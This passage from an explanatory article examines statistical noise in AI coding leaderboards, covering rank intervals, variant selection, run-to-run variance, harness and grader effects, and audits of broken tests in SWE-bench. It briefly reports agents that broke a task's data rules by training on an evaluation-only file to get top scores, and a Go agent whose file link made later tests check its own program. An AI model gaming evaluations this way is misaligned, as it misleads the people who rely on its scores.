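
They also tested the correction by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.4 points, which the correction reduced to 0.7. The correction works better on average than for any one leaderboard, because it removes most of the bias towards lucky winners but leaves most of the ordinary noise. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the average error in the winner's score from 1.41 to 0.21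 points, but the typical size of the error in a single simulation fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. It also uses only the released attempts, so it doesn't account for how scores might change if the models tried the tasks again.

### Multiple comparisons with the best

*The Leaderboard Lottery* uses simulations to measure how often the listed winner is the best model. The simulations imitate version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, so the results are for general benchmarks, not coding. When the simulations drew new samples of prompts, the listed winner was the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the test. Those figures count a winner as wrong even if it trails the best model by a tenth of a point, so they don't show how much worse the winner is.

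The paper's remedy is an older statistical method called multiple comparisons with the best, which replaces the single winner with a set of models that could plausibly be the best. When every model has attempted the same tasks, a bootstrap version can work like this:

1. Pick one model as the candidate. Calculate each rival's lead over it and the standard error of that lead. Rivals with lower scores have negative leads.
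2. Draw a new sample of tasks with replacement and recalculate the leads. For each rival, note by how many standard errors its lead has grown compared with the original, and record the largest of these increases.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and find the cutoff c that 95% of the recorded increases stay below.
4. Reject the candidate if any rival's original lead is more than c standard errors. Otherwise, keep it as a possible winner.
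5. Do the same for every other model.

The resulting set includes the true best model in at least about 95% of samples. No rival is truly better than that model, so a rival can lead it only by chance, and a chance lead exceeds the cutoff in at most about 5% of samples. The method tests every model, but the set omits the true best only if the test of that model wrongly rejects it. The cutoff therefore has to account for comparisons between one candidate and all its rivals, but not between all pairs in the table.

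For ten models whose leads have equal standard errors and typical correlations, c is about 2.4. If the standard error of a gap is 5 points, as on 100 tasks with one attempt each, any model within 12 points of the leader could still be the best. Separating two models chosen in advance would take a lead of only about 8 points by the same one-sided standard.

In *The Leaderboard Lottery*, these sets met the 95% target and contained between 8 and 35 models. A set of 35 is little help to a reader who needs one model, except perhaps to choose the cheapest. But the size of the set is a fair measure of how uncertain it is which model ranks first.

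### Intervals for ranks

An interval for the rank of a model in the middle of a table can be built from two counts, the number of models that are significantly better and the number that are significantly worse. If four of 26 models are significantly better than a given model and ten are significantly worse, its rank is between 5 and 16. The tests have to correct for the number of comparisons.

Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show that such an interval depends on what the tests treat as random. They analyse MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark divided into academic subjects, and find that the rankings vary substantially between subjects. They argue that anyone comparing models has to take this variation into account. An interval that allows only for the choice of questions can be narrow even when the models change places from one subject to the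 next. On a coding benchmark, programming languages or source projects could take the place of subjects.

Xu and colleagues instead build their rank intervals from the ranks each entry gets in the resampled leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. The middle 80% of ranks ran from 1 to 6 for both leaders and from 2 to 13 for the fourth-place entry. In *What Comes Next?*, by contrast, the leading system came first in 88% of resamples and beat its only close rival in 89%.

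The top groups in the table of benchmarks come from these intervals. Starting from the leader, Xu and colleagues add the next entry as long as all the intervals in the group share at least one rank. All 13 entries in the top group on SWE-bench Verified could plausibly rank sixth. This rule prevents the long chains that *What Comes Next?* warns about, but the size of the group depends on the confidence level. It has 24 entries with 95% intervals and 29 with 99%. The group therefore shows which positions are unsettled, but it is not evidence that its members are equally good.

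### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer can create the same kind of selection in private by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, documents this on Chatbot Arena, a general leaderboard where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and choose the better answer (Willison, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, 2025). A handful of companies could test many private variants and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models.

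The Arena's operators replied that all companies were welcome to submit more models, so a company that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. This reply concerns fairness between companies, but the best of 27 noisy scores would be too high even if every company had submitted 27 models. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still reports 27 variants, although its abstract attributes them to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

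On a benchmark with a standard error of 2 points, the best of 27 equally good variants with independent errors would score about 4 points too high. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, however, so picking the best one inflates the score less. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured correlations between the scores of related public models, from about 0.57 for the least similar pair to 0.985 for near-copies. The 4-point inflation would fall to 2.6 points at the lower correlation and 0.5 at the higher.

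Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being significant. In 391 of 394 pairs of adjacent models on version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the lead wasn't significant even if the company had tried only one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, while the top model's lead was 2.61. Under the strictest version of the calculation, the top model's lead remains significant for up to eight variants if their correlations are at least 0.56, but 27 variants would require correlations of at least 0.85. Hidden selection therefore matters mainly for the few leads that are large enough to look convincing.

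These results come from general leaderboards, but the same arithmetic applies to coding benchmarks, including to repeated runs of one model. If a developer ran a model four times on DeepSWE's 113 tasks and reported the best run instead of the average, the score would be about 2 points too high, assuming Zhou and colleagues' median split of the variance and a pass rate of 67%. DeepSWE averages all four runs, but its default table shows each model at its best effort level. Readers can switch to a view of all levels. Effort levels do differ, so most of the best level's advantage is probably genuine, but the choice of level affects how large a gap readers see.

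### GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE

The order of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE is a good case to test in full because Luu, a well-known critic, has questioned it and published the counts. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu argues that most DeepSWE tasks are either very easy or very hard for the best models, so a small subset decides their order. According to Luu, changing "a few tasks (out of about 100)" would move Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5. The claim remains in the version of the page with updates from September 2026, which also puts Opus 4.8 13% behind.

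That matches the official figures in Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), which gives GPT-5.5 67% and Opus 4.8 54%, both at "xhigh" effort. In the seventh part of the benchmarking exercises, Luu breaks the result down by task. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 of the 113 tasks, Opus 4.8 did better on 22, and they tied on 34.

A sign test ignores the ties and treats the other 79 tasks as coin tosses. The difference between wins and losses, divided by its standard error, is

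z = (57 − 22)/√(57 + 22) = 35/8.9 = 3.9

Two evenly matched models would produce a split this uneven about once in 10,000 comparisons. The eight models in DeepSWE's table form 28 pairs, and the difference remains significant after a Šidák correction for all of them, which requires a z of 3.1. The test counts tasks rather than attempts, so the four attempts per task don't exaggerate the evidence.

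The sign test doesn't use the size of each win. The total gap is 13% of 113 tasks, or 14.7 tasks. If wins by either model were about the same size on average, a typical win was 14.7/35, or 0.42 of a task, which is between one and two of the four attempts. A win can only be a quarter, a half, three-quarters or all of a task, so this average limits how much the sizes can vary. The standard error of the gap must then be between about 3.2 and 3.9 points, which makes the gap at least 3.3 standard errors. A 95% interval for the gap is roughly 6 to 20 points.

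#### How many tasks would reverse the order

Removing a task that GPT-5.5 passed four times and Opus 4.8 never passed shrinks the gap by one task. If there were enough such tasks, removing 15 would put Opus 4.8 ahead. If most of GPT-5.5's wins were by smaller margins, it would take more removals, up to about 35.

Luu writes about changing tasks, which is more efficient than removing them. If GPT-5.5 won a task by four passes to none, replacing it with one that Opus 4.8 wins by the same margin moves the gap by two tasks, so eight such replacements would be enough. If the wins on both sides were of typical size, it would take about 18. Either way, someone would have to choose the tasks deliberately, because removing 15 at random would reduce the lead by only about two tasks on average.

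So "a few" is too low for this pair, and the 79 tasks on which the two models' results differed are too many to call a small subset. Luu's point holds much better for models with close scores. Claude Fable 5 leads DeepSWE with 70%, about three and a half tasks ahead of GPT-5.5, and two perfect replacements could reverse that order. On SWE-bench Verified, models ranked next to each other near the top are typically one task apart, so a single replacement could reverse their order.

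At "max" effort, Opus 4.8 scores 59%, which reduces GPT-5.5's lead to 8 points, or about nine tasks. Five perfect replacements could reverse that lead. If the standard error is still around 3.5 points, the lead is about 2.3 standard errors, which is significant for two models chosen in advance but not after correcting for all 28 pairs.

#### Chance and the choice of tasks

The earlier version of Datacurve's benchmark gives a rough check on run-to-run luck. Version 1.1 kept the same engineering tasks but changed how the models run and how their code is graded, and removed some unreliable tests. Several scores moved noticeably, and Gemini 3.5 Flash rose 9 points. But at "xhigh" effort, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 12 points in the first version and 13 in version 1.1.

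Both versions use the same problems, so their agreement can't rule out a lucky choice of tasks. The sign test, however, is good evidence that GPT-5.5 would also lead on another 113 Datacurve problems written in the same way. It is no evidence about other kinds of work, and Luu's criticism is strongest on this point. Only four of the 79 tasks on which the models differed were in Rust, which Luu often writes with coding agents, and none of the four had much to do with Luu's own work. Four tasks are also too few for a statistically significant result, even if one model had won them all.

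A benchmark built from other tasks could reverse the order even if chance played no part. In Luu's small experiments, GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.8 at speeding up a piece of code, while Opus 4.8 did better at writing a program that plays the card game Lost Cities. Luu ran Opus 4.8 only a few times, so those results are much less certain than DeepSWE's, but more attempts at either task would not show which task a programmer should care about.

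## Experiments that repeat the same test

Luu began the experiments with those two tasks, and a third, to check a prompting trick called caveman mode. It tells a model to write in clipped, caveman-like English so that it uses fewer tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for. The savings advertised in its documentation are 65% in one place and 75% in another, and people at Luu's workplace kept recommending it. Luu tried it on the three small tasks, with up to 50 runs for each combination of model, effort level and prompt. Two of the tasks are to speed up code for WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run fast programs. The third is to write the Lost Cities program, which gets 10 milliseconds per move. Luu spent about 15 seconds setting up each task, so the tasks are crude, but they are good enough to show how much one model's results vary across identical runs.

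### Fifty runs of one task

The table shows how the averages for GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" effort changed on the first optimization task. A speedup of 1.0 means the code ran no faster than before.

| Runs of each | Speedup, standard | Speedup, caveman | Cost per run, standard | Cost per run, caveman | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.987 | 1.027 | $23.10 | $12.10 | 48% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $40.38 | $12.45 | 69% |
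| 50 | 1.01 | 1.03 | $24.21 | $17.97 | 26% |

After two runs, caveman mode seemed to cut costs by 69%, the saving promised in its documentation. Much of that difference came from the second standard run, which must have cost about $58. Over 50 runs, the saving fell to 26%. It is probably still real (p = 0.005), but the estimate from two runs was far too high.

The effect on quality is less clear. Luu's Bayesian analysis gave a 96% probability that caveman mode produced faster code on this task, but only 17% on the second optimization task, and a 4% probability that it produced a better Lost Cities program. None of these figures is overwhelming, and Luu calculated nine of them (for quality, cost and time on each of three tasks), so part of the reversal may be luck. The results were more mixed with more models and effort levels, and Luu decided that the average difference was too small for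 caveman mode to be worth using.

On the first task, single runs of GPT-5.5 at xhigh had a standard deviation of 0.075. The best GPT condition, GPT-5.4 at xhigh with caveman mode, averaged 1.055, and the worst, GPT-5.4 mini at low effort, averaged 0.986. The gap of 0.069 is smaller than the standard deviation, so it is tempting to call the two conditions indistinguishable. But the standard deviation describes how far a single run tends to fall from the average. An average of 50 runs is much more precise, with a standard error of

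0.075/√50 = 0.011

The gap between two such averages has a standard error of 0.015, so the measured gap is about 4.6 standard errors if both conditions had 50 runs and varied about as much as GPT-5.5. Picking the best and worst of two dozen equally good conditions would produce a gap of only about 0.04 by chance, so the difference is probably real. It matters to someone who runs thousands of similar jobs but hardly helps with a single job, because the worse condition would still score higher about 26% of the time if each were run once.

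*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) repeated one task just as often and analysed it in more detail. Agents had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Each of six harness-model pairings ran 52 times. Among runs that followed the task's data rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. In comparisons of two harnesses on the same model with three runs each, the weaker harness scored higher 28 to 44% of the time.

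By the same power calculation as for tasks, the number of runs that each side needs to detect a true gap δ is

n = 16σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. To separate the best and worst harnesses on GLM-5.3 Flash, a small open model, would take about 113 runs of each. An upgrade to the larger GLM-5.3 would show up with about 21. In the experiment that upgrade raised the average by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors, and yet one run of each model favoured the smaller one 28% of the time.

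Even 52 runs establish the ranking only for this task and this data. The agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006, the same year as the flights used for scoring. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka applied the same programs to flights from 2007, the gap between the best and worst pairings fell from 0.0095 to 0.0021, which more runs on the 2006 flights could not have revealed. Repeated tests can also still mislead if only the best run is reported. The seven highest scores among the 312 runs all came from programs that broke the data rules, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation.

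### Whole benchmarks, run again

Chance can strongly affect the result on a single task, but much of that effect cancels out over hundreds of tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much remains on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperatures and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts. Across the twelve combinations, the gap between the lowest and highest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

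A benchmark total can stay steady across runs even when the results on individual tasks change. In one harness, Devstral-2 solved 76% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 49% all five times, so more than a quarter of the tasks passed in some attempts and failed in others. Its total still had a standard deviation of just 1.1 points, because lucky passes and unlucky failures mostly offset each other.

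With the temperature set to zero, the standard deviation of the totals stayed the same or rose in all six pairings of model and harness. In theory, a model at temperature zero always picks the most likely next token, but rounding in the hardware depends on how the computer divides up the work, and a tiny difference can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. In one example, two runs at temperature zero wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in Django, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. The first difference typically came within the first 1% of an attempt, so its effects had plenty of time to grow.

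With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the formula above requires nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the same numbers. With one run per agent, the smallest detectable improvement is 6 points, which matches Wang's rule of thumb. But nine runs only show that an agent is better on these 500 tasks.

The models in that study are weaker than those now at the top of leaderboards. Newer models' scores still vary between runs, though perhaps not all to the same degree. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests changes to 32 web applications, ran several commercial models three times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so even this sixfold difference is barely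 significant. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.001 apart, which is a tie because the gap is far smaller than the variation between runs.

A low standard deviation doesn't always indicate a good measurement, because the score of an agent that nearly always fails has little room to vary. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which asks for improvements to qualities such as a program's speed, one agent preserved the program's behaviour in exactly 4.8% of its attempts in each of five runs. *AgentSWE* (2026) evaluated an unchanged agent five times on a measure based on Terminal-Bench and found a standard deviation of 14.5. With that much variation, if a developer changed the agent and its score rose by ten, the rise could be due to chance alone.

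Scores vary most between repeated runs in small categories. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web-development benchmark, gives a model feedback from a simulated user only after its first attempt fails, so first attempts with and without the simulated user are the same experiment. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. The difference between the two totals therefore has a standard error of about 11 tasks, or only 1.1 points. But each project has only about 20 tasks, and more than half of the projects had different pass rates in the two runs. In a second pair of runs, with another model, one project's score fell from 60% to 25%. A leaderboard that listed projects separately would have shown this as a large decline in skill.

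### Memory, time limits and providers

The computing resources available to an agent can change its score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different amounts of resources and published the results in February 2026 in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*. Scores with the least and most resources differed by 6 points (p < 0.01), which is more than the gap between many neighbouring entries on the leaderboard.

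The extra resources helped in two ways. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory. If the evaluator enforces that amount strictly, the system kills any program that exceeds it, even briefly, and the attempt fails even if the model's approach was right. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) explains that extra resources mainly prevent these failures up to about three times the recommended amount. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before. With plenty of memory, an agent can install large libraries or run demanding tests, while a tight limit favours an agent that writes something small from scratch. So the limit may affect which model comes first as well as how high they all score.

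On SWE-bench the effect was smaller. Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 227 problems per memory setting, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the standard memory than with the standard amount. If run-to-run luck makes up about a quarter of the variance there, as it does for the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study, that difference is only about two standard errors. More attempts would give a more precise estimate of memory's effect, but scores from small and large machines would still not be comparable.

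Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify, for each task, both the resources guaranteed to an agent and a higher limit at which the system stops it. The two should be far enough apart to allow for brief peaks in use, but close enough that scores at each differ by no more than the noise. Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method when it set new time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or answers that exceed the length limit.

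The company that hosts the model can also affect its score. Epoch AI tested several open models through different companies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. Some companies cut answers short, and others returned error messages when they received too many requests. One did not receive the effort setting, so OpenAI's gpt-oss scored the same at all three effort levels. Occasional outages average out over enough attempts if they hit every model equally, but repeating the test does not correct for a cut-off that is always too short.

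### The same model in another harness

The re-analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 also compared the scores of models that appear on the leaderboard with more than one harness. Claude Opus 4.5's scores spanned 15 points across four harnesses, and Claude Haiku 4.5's differed by 22 points between two. Gemini 3 Pro's scores with four harnesses were within 4 points of each other. Random variation between runs would typically spread the scores of four equally good harnesses over two or three points, so it could explain most of the span for Gemini but not the one for Opus 4.5. These figures come from public entries rather than a controlled experiment, so anything else the teams did differently, such as choosing another effort level, is counted as an effect of the harness.

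Epoch AI found similarly large effects on SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model. Epoch AI considers the harness the most important choice in setting up such a benchmark, especially for weaker models. According to its page on SWE-bench Verified, it upgraded its own harness significantly in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade aren't directly comparable.

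Most comparisons of harnesses lack a basic control, a second run of the same harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and reports gaps of 0 to 8 points between harnesses for the same model. It ran each combination only once, so nobody can tell how much of an 8-point gap a rerun would have produced. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) has the same problem. One model solved 18 of 47 game-development tasks in Claude Code and 18 in Codex CLI, but only ten tasks were solved in both. The two harnesses may have different strengths, but two runs in a single harness might also have disagreed on many tasks.

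*What Does a Harness Buy?* tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged as a control. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when the harness was switched and when the same run was repeated. On the larger set of about 445 tasks, eight of twelve gaps between harnesses were probably no more than 5 points. Averaged over four models, the scores for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

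There were real exceptions, in opposite directions. On the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently in part because the model's answers sometimes hit a length limit and OpenCode didn't ask it to continue. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) also found that the gap between harnesses depended on the model. The harness nanobot was 10.3 points behind the best of seven harnesses with one model and 2.1 points behind with another.

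Harnesses matter a lot in some studies and little in others. One likely reason is that a harness sometimes doesn't work properly with a particular model or benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an experiment in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A large harness effect may therefore be a compatibility fault that a software update can fix. The cause hardly matters to someone reading a leaderboard, because the effect can put the better model in second place either way.

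Using one standard harness for every model removes the most obvious difference between their test setups, but it can put a model at a disadvantage if the harness suits it badly. Letting each company use its own harness comes closer to testing what customers buy, but it ranks products rather than models. Epoch AI accepts both approaches for different purposes. In either case, repeated attempts can't separate a model's effect on the score from the effect of the harness it always runs in.

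### Grading the same answer again

In the experiments described so far, the tests were fixed and only the solutions varied. When a language model does the grading, the same solution can pass one time and fail the next. Luu had an agent repeat the Senior SWE-Bench grading ten times on the published solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was apparently also the original grader. The new verdicts on whether a solution was "tasteful" differed from the official ones 23% of the time. The official verdict differed from the most common verdict among the ten repeats in 21% of cases.

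Most of the disagreement came from the part of the grading that compares the solution's style with an expert's. The result of that comparison changed in 32% of cases, compared with 5% for whether the solution follows the project's usual practices and 3% for the task's own list of requirements. A solution has to pass every check, including a limit on length, so one unstable judgement can change the overall verdict. Cutoffs make this worse, because a small change in a mark near the cutoff can turn a pass into a failure.

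If 23 of 100 verdicts changed on a second grading, the standard error of the change in the score would be nearly 5 points. At the time, Luu saw people treat a lead of 25.0% over 24.4% on this benchmark as meaningful. Grading every solution several times and taking the majority verdict would reduce the noise with far fewer resources than producing new solutions. More attempts would also help if each one gets its own grading.

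Neither would correct a grader that is too strict or too lenient. When Luu replaced Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader, the number of solutions judged tasteful fell by more than half for both models. It isn't clear which grader was closer to the judgement of experienced programmers. Snorkel AI (2026) announced in a July update that it now averages the marks of two graders, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Scores fell by around 4% on average, and grading the same patch again gave more consistent results. Using models from two companies should also make the grading less likely to favour one company's style. But two graders can share a preference, and averaging their marks wouldn't reveal it.

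### Ratings from programming contests

AI companies sometimes report a model's rating on Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests, because readers can compare it with the ratings of human programmers. The reported ratings can vary a lot, even for the same model. DeepSeek first gave R1 a rating of 2,029, and a later report gave the same version 1,530. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes. They collected 37 contests from 2025, built their own tests and compared five models with the people who had taken part.

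The rating comes from the model's rank m in a contest. Each human participant i has a known rating rᵢ, and the model's rating r is the number that solves

m = Σ 1/(1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

Each term is the chance that participant i beats a model with rating r, so the sum is roughly the number of participants who should finish ahead of it. If the model does better than its rating predicts, r has to go up until the two sides match.

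A participant may submit several solutions to a problem but loses points for wrong ones submitted before the first correct one. An evaluator who generates several solutions at once therefore has to choose the order in which to submit them. Zheng and colleagues compared the best order, which puts a correct solution first, with the worst, which puts all the failures first. The same solutions from Qwen3-235B earned up to 394 more rating points in the best order, but most differences were much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average difference was 17 points with three solutions per problem and 70 with nine. The difference grows because a larger batch usually contains more failures.

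Contest choice had an even larger effect. Codeforces has four divisions, from Division 1 for the strongest programmers to Division 4 for beginners. DeepSeek v3.1 had an average rating of 2,070 in Division 2 but 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. Each average covers only two contests, so some of the difference may be luck. In one Division 1 contest, the same model solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings for the two runs differed by 1,348 points. Almost all strong programmers solve at least one problem, so a model that solves none falls to the bottom of the rankings.

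Averaging over eight contests made the ratings steadier, but MiniMax-M2 still averaged 1,832 in its first run, 1,503 in its second and 1,483 in its third. By the usual Elo formula, a 349-point gap between two models means the higher-rated one wins about 88% of the time, yet this gap was between two runs of the same model. Kimi K2 varied less, staying between 1,919 and 1,948 over its three runs. A comparison of two ratings is only useful if both models attempted the same contests under the same submission rule, preferably several times.

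### How large the effects are

The table compares the main results. Figures marked "up to" are the largest of many comparisons, so a typical effect would be smaller.

| What changed | Test | Size of the effect | Do more attempts average it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One optimization task | Standard deviation of 0.075 in speedup | Yes |
| Nothing | SWE-bench Verified, ten runs | 2.2 to 6.0 points between the lowest and highest run | Yes |
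| Nothing | Codeforces, average of eight contests | Up to 349 rating points | Yes |
| Task | Caveman mode on three small tasks | Its apparent effect on quality reversed | No, this needs more tasks |
| Computing resources | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | No |
| Memory, one to five times the standard amount | 227 SWE-bench problems | 1.54 points | No |
| Harness | Terminal-Bench 2.0 entries with the same model | 4 to 22 points | No |
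| Harness | About 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Within 5 points in 8 of 12 comparisons | No |
| Nothing, same grader used again | Senior SWE-Bench | 23% of verdicts differed from the official ones | Yes, if each attempt gets its own grading |
| Grader model | Senior SWE-Bench | Tasteful solutions fell by more than half | No |
| Order of submissions | Codeforces | Up to 394 rating points | No, this needs a fixed rule |
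| Contest division | Codeforces | Up to 1,122 rating points | No, this needs the same contests for every model |

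## Audits of tasks and scoring rules

Luu examined a comparison of programming languages in which AI agents wrote a small version-control program 600 times. The only failures were in Rust and Haskell. The Rust failures were all caused by a test that tried to run a file that didn't exist, although the comparison's author had suggested that difficult languages make extra work for a model. The first agent to work in Go then created a link from the missing file's location to its own program, so the test checked that Go program from then on, regardless of which language it was supposed to be testing. Rust got a perfect score when Luu tested it on its own program. Another test reported a pass regardless of the result of its check. More runs with the same tests would have repeated both mistakes.

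### How faulty tests change a score

Let q be the share of a model's attempts that are correct, r the share of correct attempts that the tests reject, and a the share of faulty attempts that they accept. Then

observed pass rate = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a = a + (1 − r − a)q

More attempts bring a model's score closer to this number, which can be far from q.

Datacurve estimated how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests misjudge solutions, according to VentureBeat. It picked 30 random tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and its own benchmark, DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether the solutions worked. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. The rates for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%. These estimates are rough because Datacurve was checking a competitor and used only 30 tasks from each benchmark.

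If these rates hold for every model, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 62.5%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 49%. The order is correct, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 13.5 because the formula multiplies every gap by 1 − r − a. An unpaired comparison with one attempt per task and 80% power then needs about 208 tasks to detect the gap, up from about 78.

The models' ranking can change if the tests reject a larger share of one model's correct solutions than of another's. Suppose the second model is right 72% of the time but tends to pick the same function names as the project's own programmers, so the tests reject only 10% of its correct solutions. It scores 67.2%, almost 5 points above the better model. With enough tasks, this wrong ranking would be statistically significant.

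### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes its tests from the change that originally fixed each bug. Programmers wrote those tests to check that particular fix, so the tests may reject other correct fixes. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to filter out tasks with this problem. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults also survived. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that the task did not state. For example, one task calls for a program to read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`,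 which the description does not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One such task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which a strong model often failed and which are therefore more likely to have faulty tests. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

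The audit also found a way the tests might give some models an advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in version 4.1. A model without this knowledge could write a good fix and still fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

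### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Five months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed.

In one review, AI agents examined each task several times. They could run the tests and search the project for conventions that would settle an unclear instruction. A researcher then made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these two figures.

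The reviewers found four main kinds of fault:

- tests that enforce details the instructions leave open
- instructions that omit something the tests require
- instructions that point the model towards the wrong behaviour
- tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions pass

The engineers agreed with the agents' choice of category in 74% of cases. The two groups disagreed most about weak tests, which were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents. They agreed more often on whether a task was broken, and "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. But both groups worked from the same list of 286 tasks, so their agreement doesn't measure how many faults the filter missed among the other 445.

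Models can pass some of the tasks classed as "broken". The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, although the engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks to be sound. Passing every sound task and every task with weak tests would give a score of 75.3%. The top model must therefore have passed other tasks, at least 5% of the total, whose main fault tends to make correct solutions fail. It may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirements.

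In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate the ranking without the broken tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and, where part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, a second score on that part.

### Leaderboards scored again

Other researchers have regraded published solutions with different tests and counted how many entries changed rank. SWE-bench Lite, in the first row, is a 300-task subset of SWE-bench.

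| Study | Leaderboard | Change to the grading | Entries that changed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost* | SWE-bench Lite | extra tests, log reader repaired | 18 of 44 |
| *UTBoost* | SWE-bench Verified | extra tests, log reader repaired | 11 of 45 |
| *SWE-ABS* | SWE-bench Verified | extra tests | 30 of 30 |
| *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | SWE-bench Verified | looser tests | up to 28 of 30 |

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had a language model write additional tests and found 345 wrong solutions that had passed. Some had passed because the software that reads the test logs misread results that ran over two lines. Before the corrections, Amazon's agent led devlo by 55.0% to 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Afterward, both scored 53.6%.

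In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model write plausible but wrong solutions, then write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 solutions that had passed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The researchers found that some of the new tests were too strict in 53 tasks and corrected them. When they left those tasks out instead, 25 entries changed rank.

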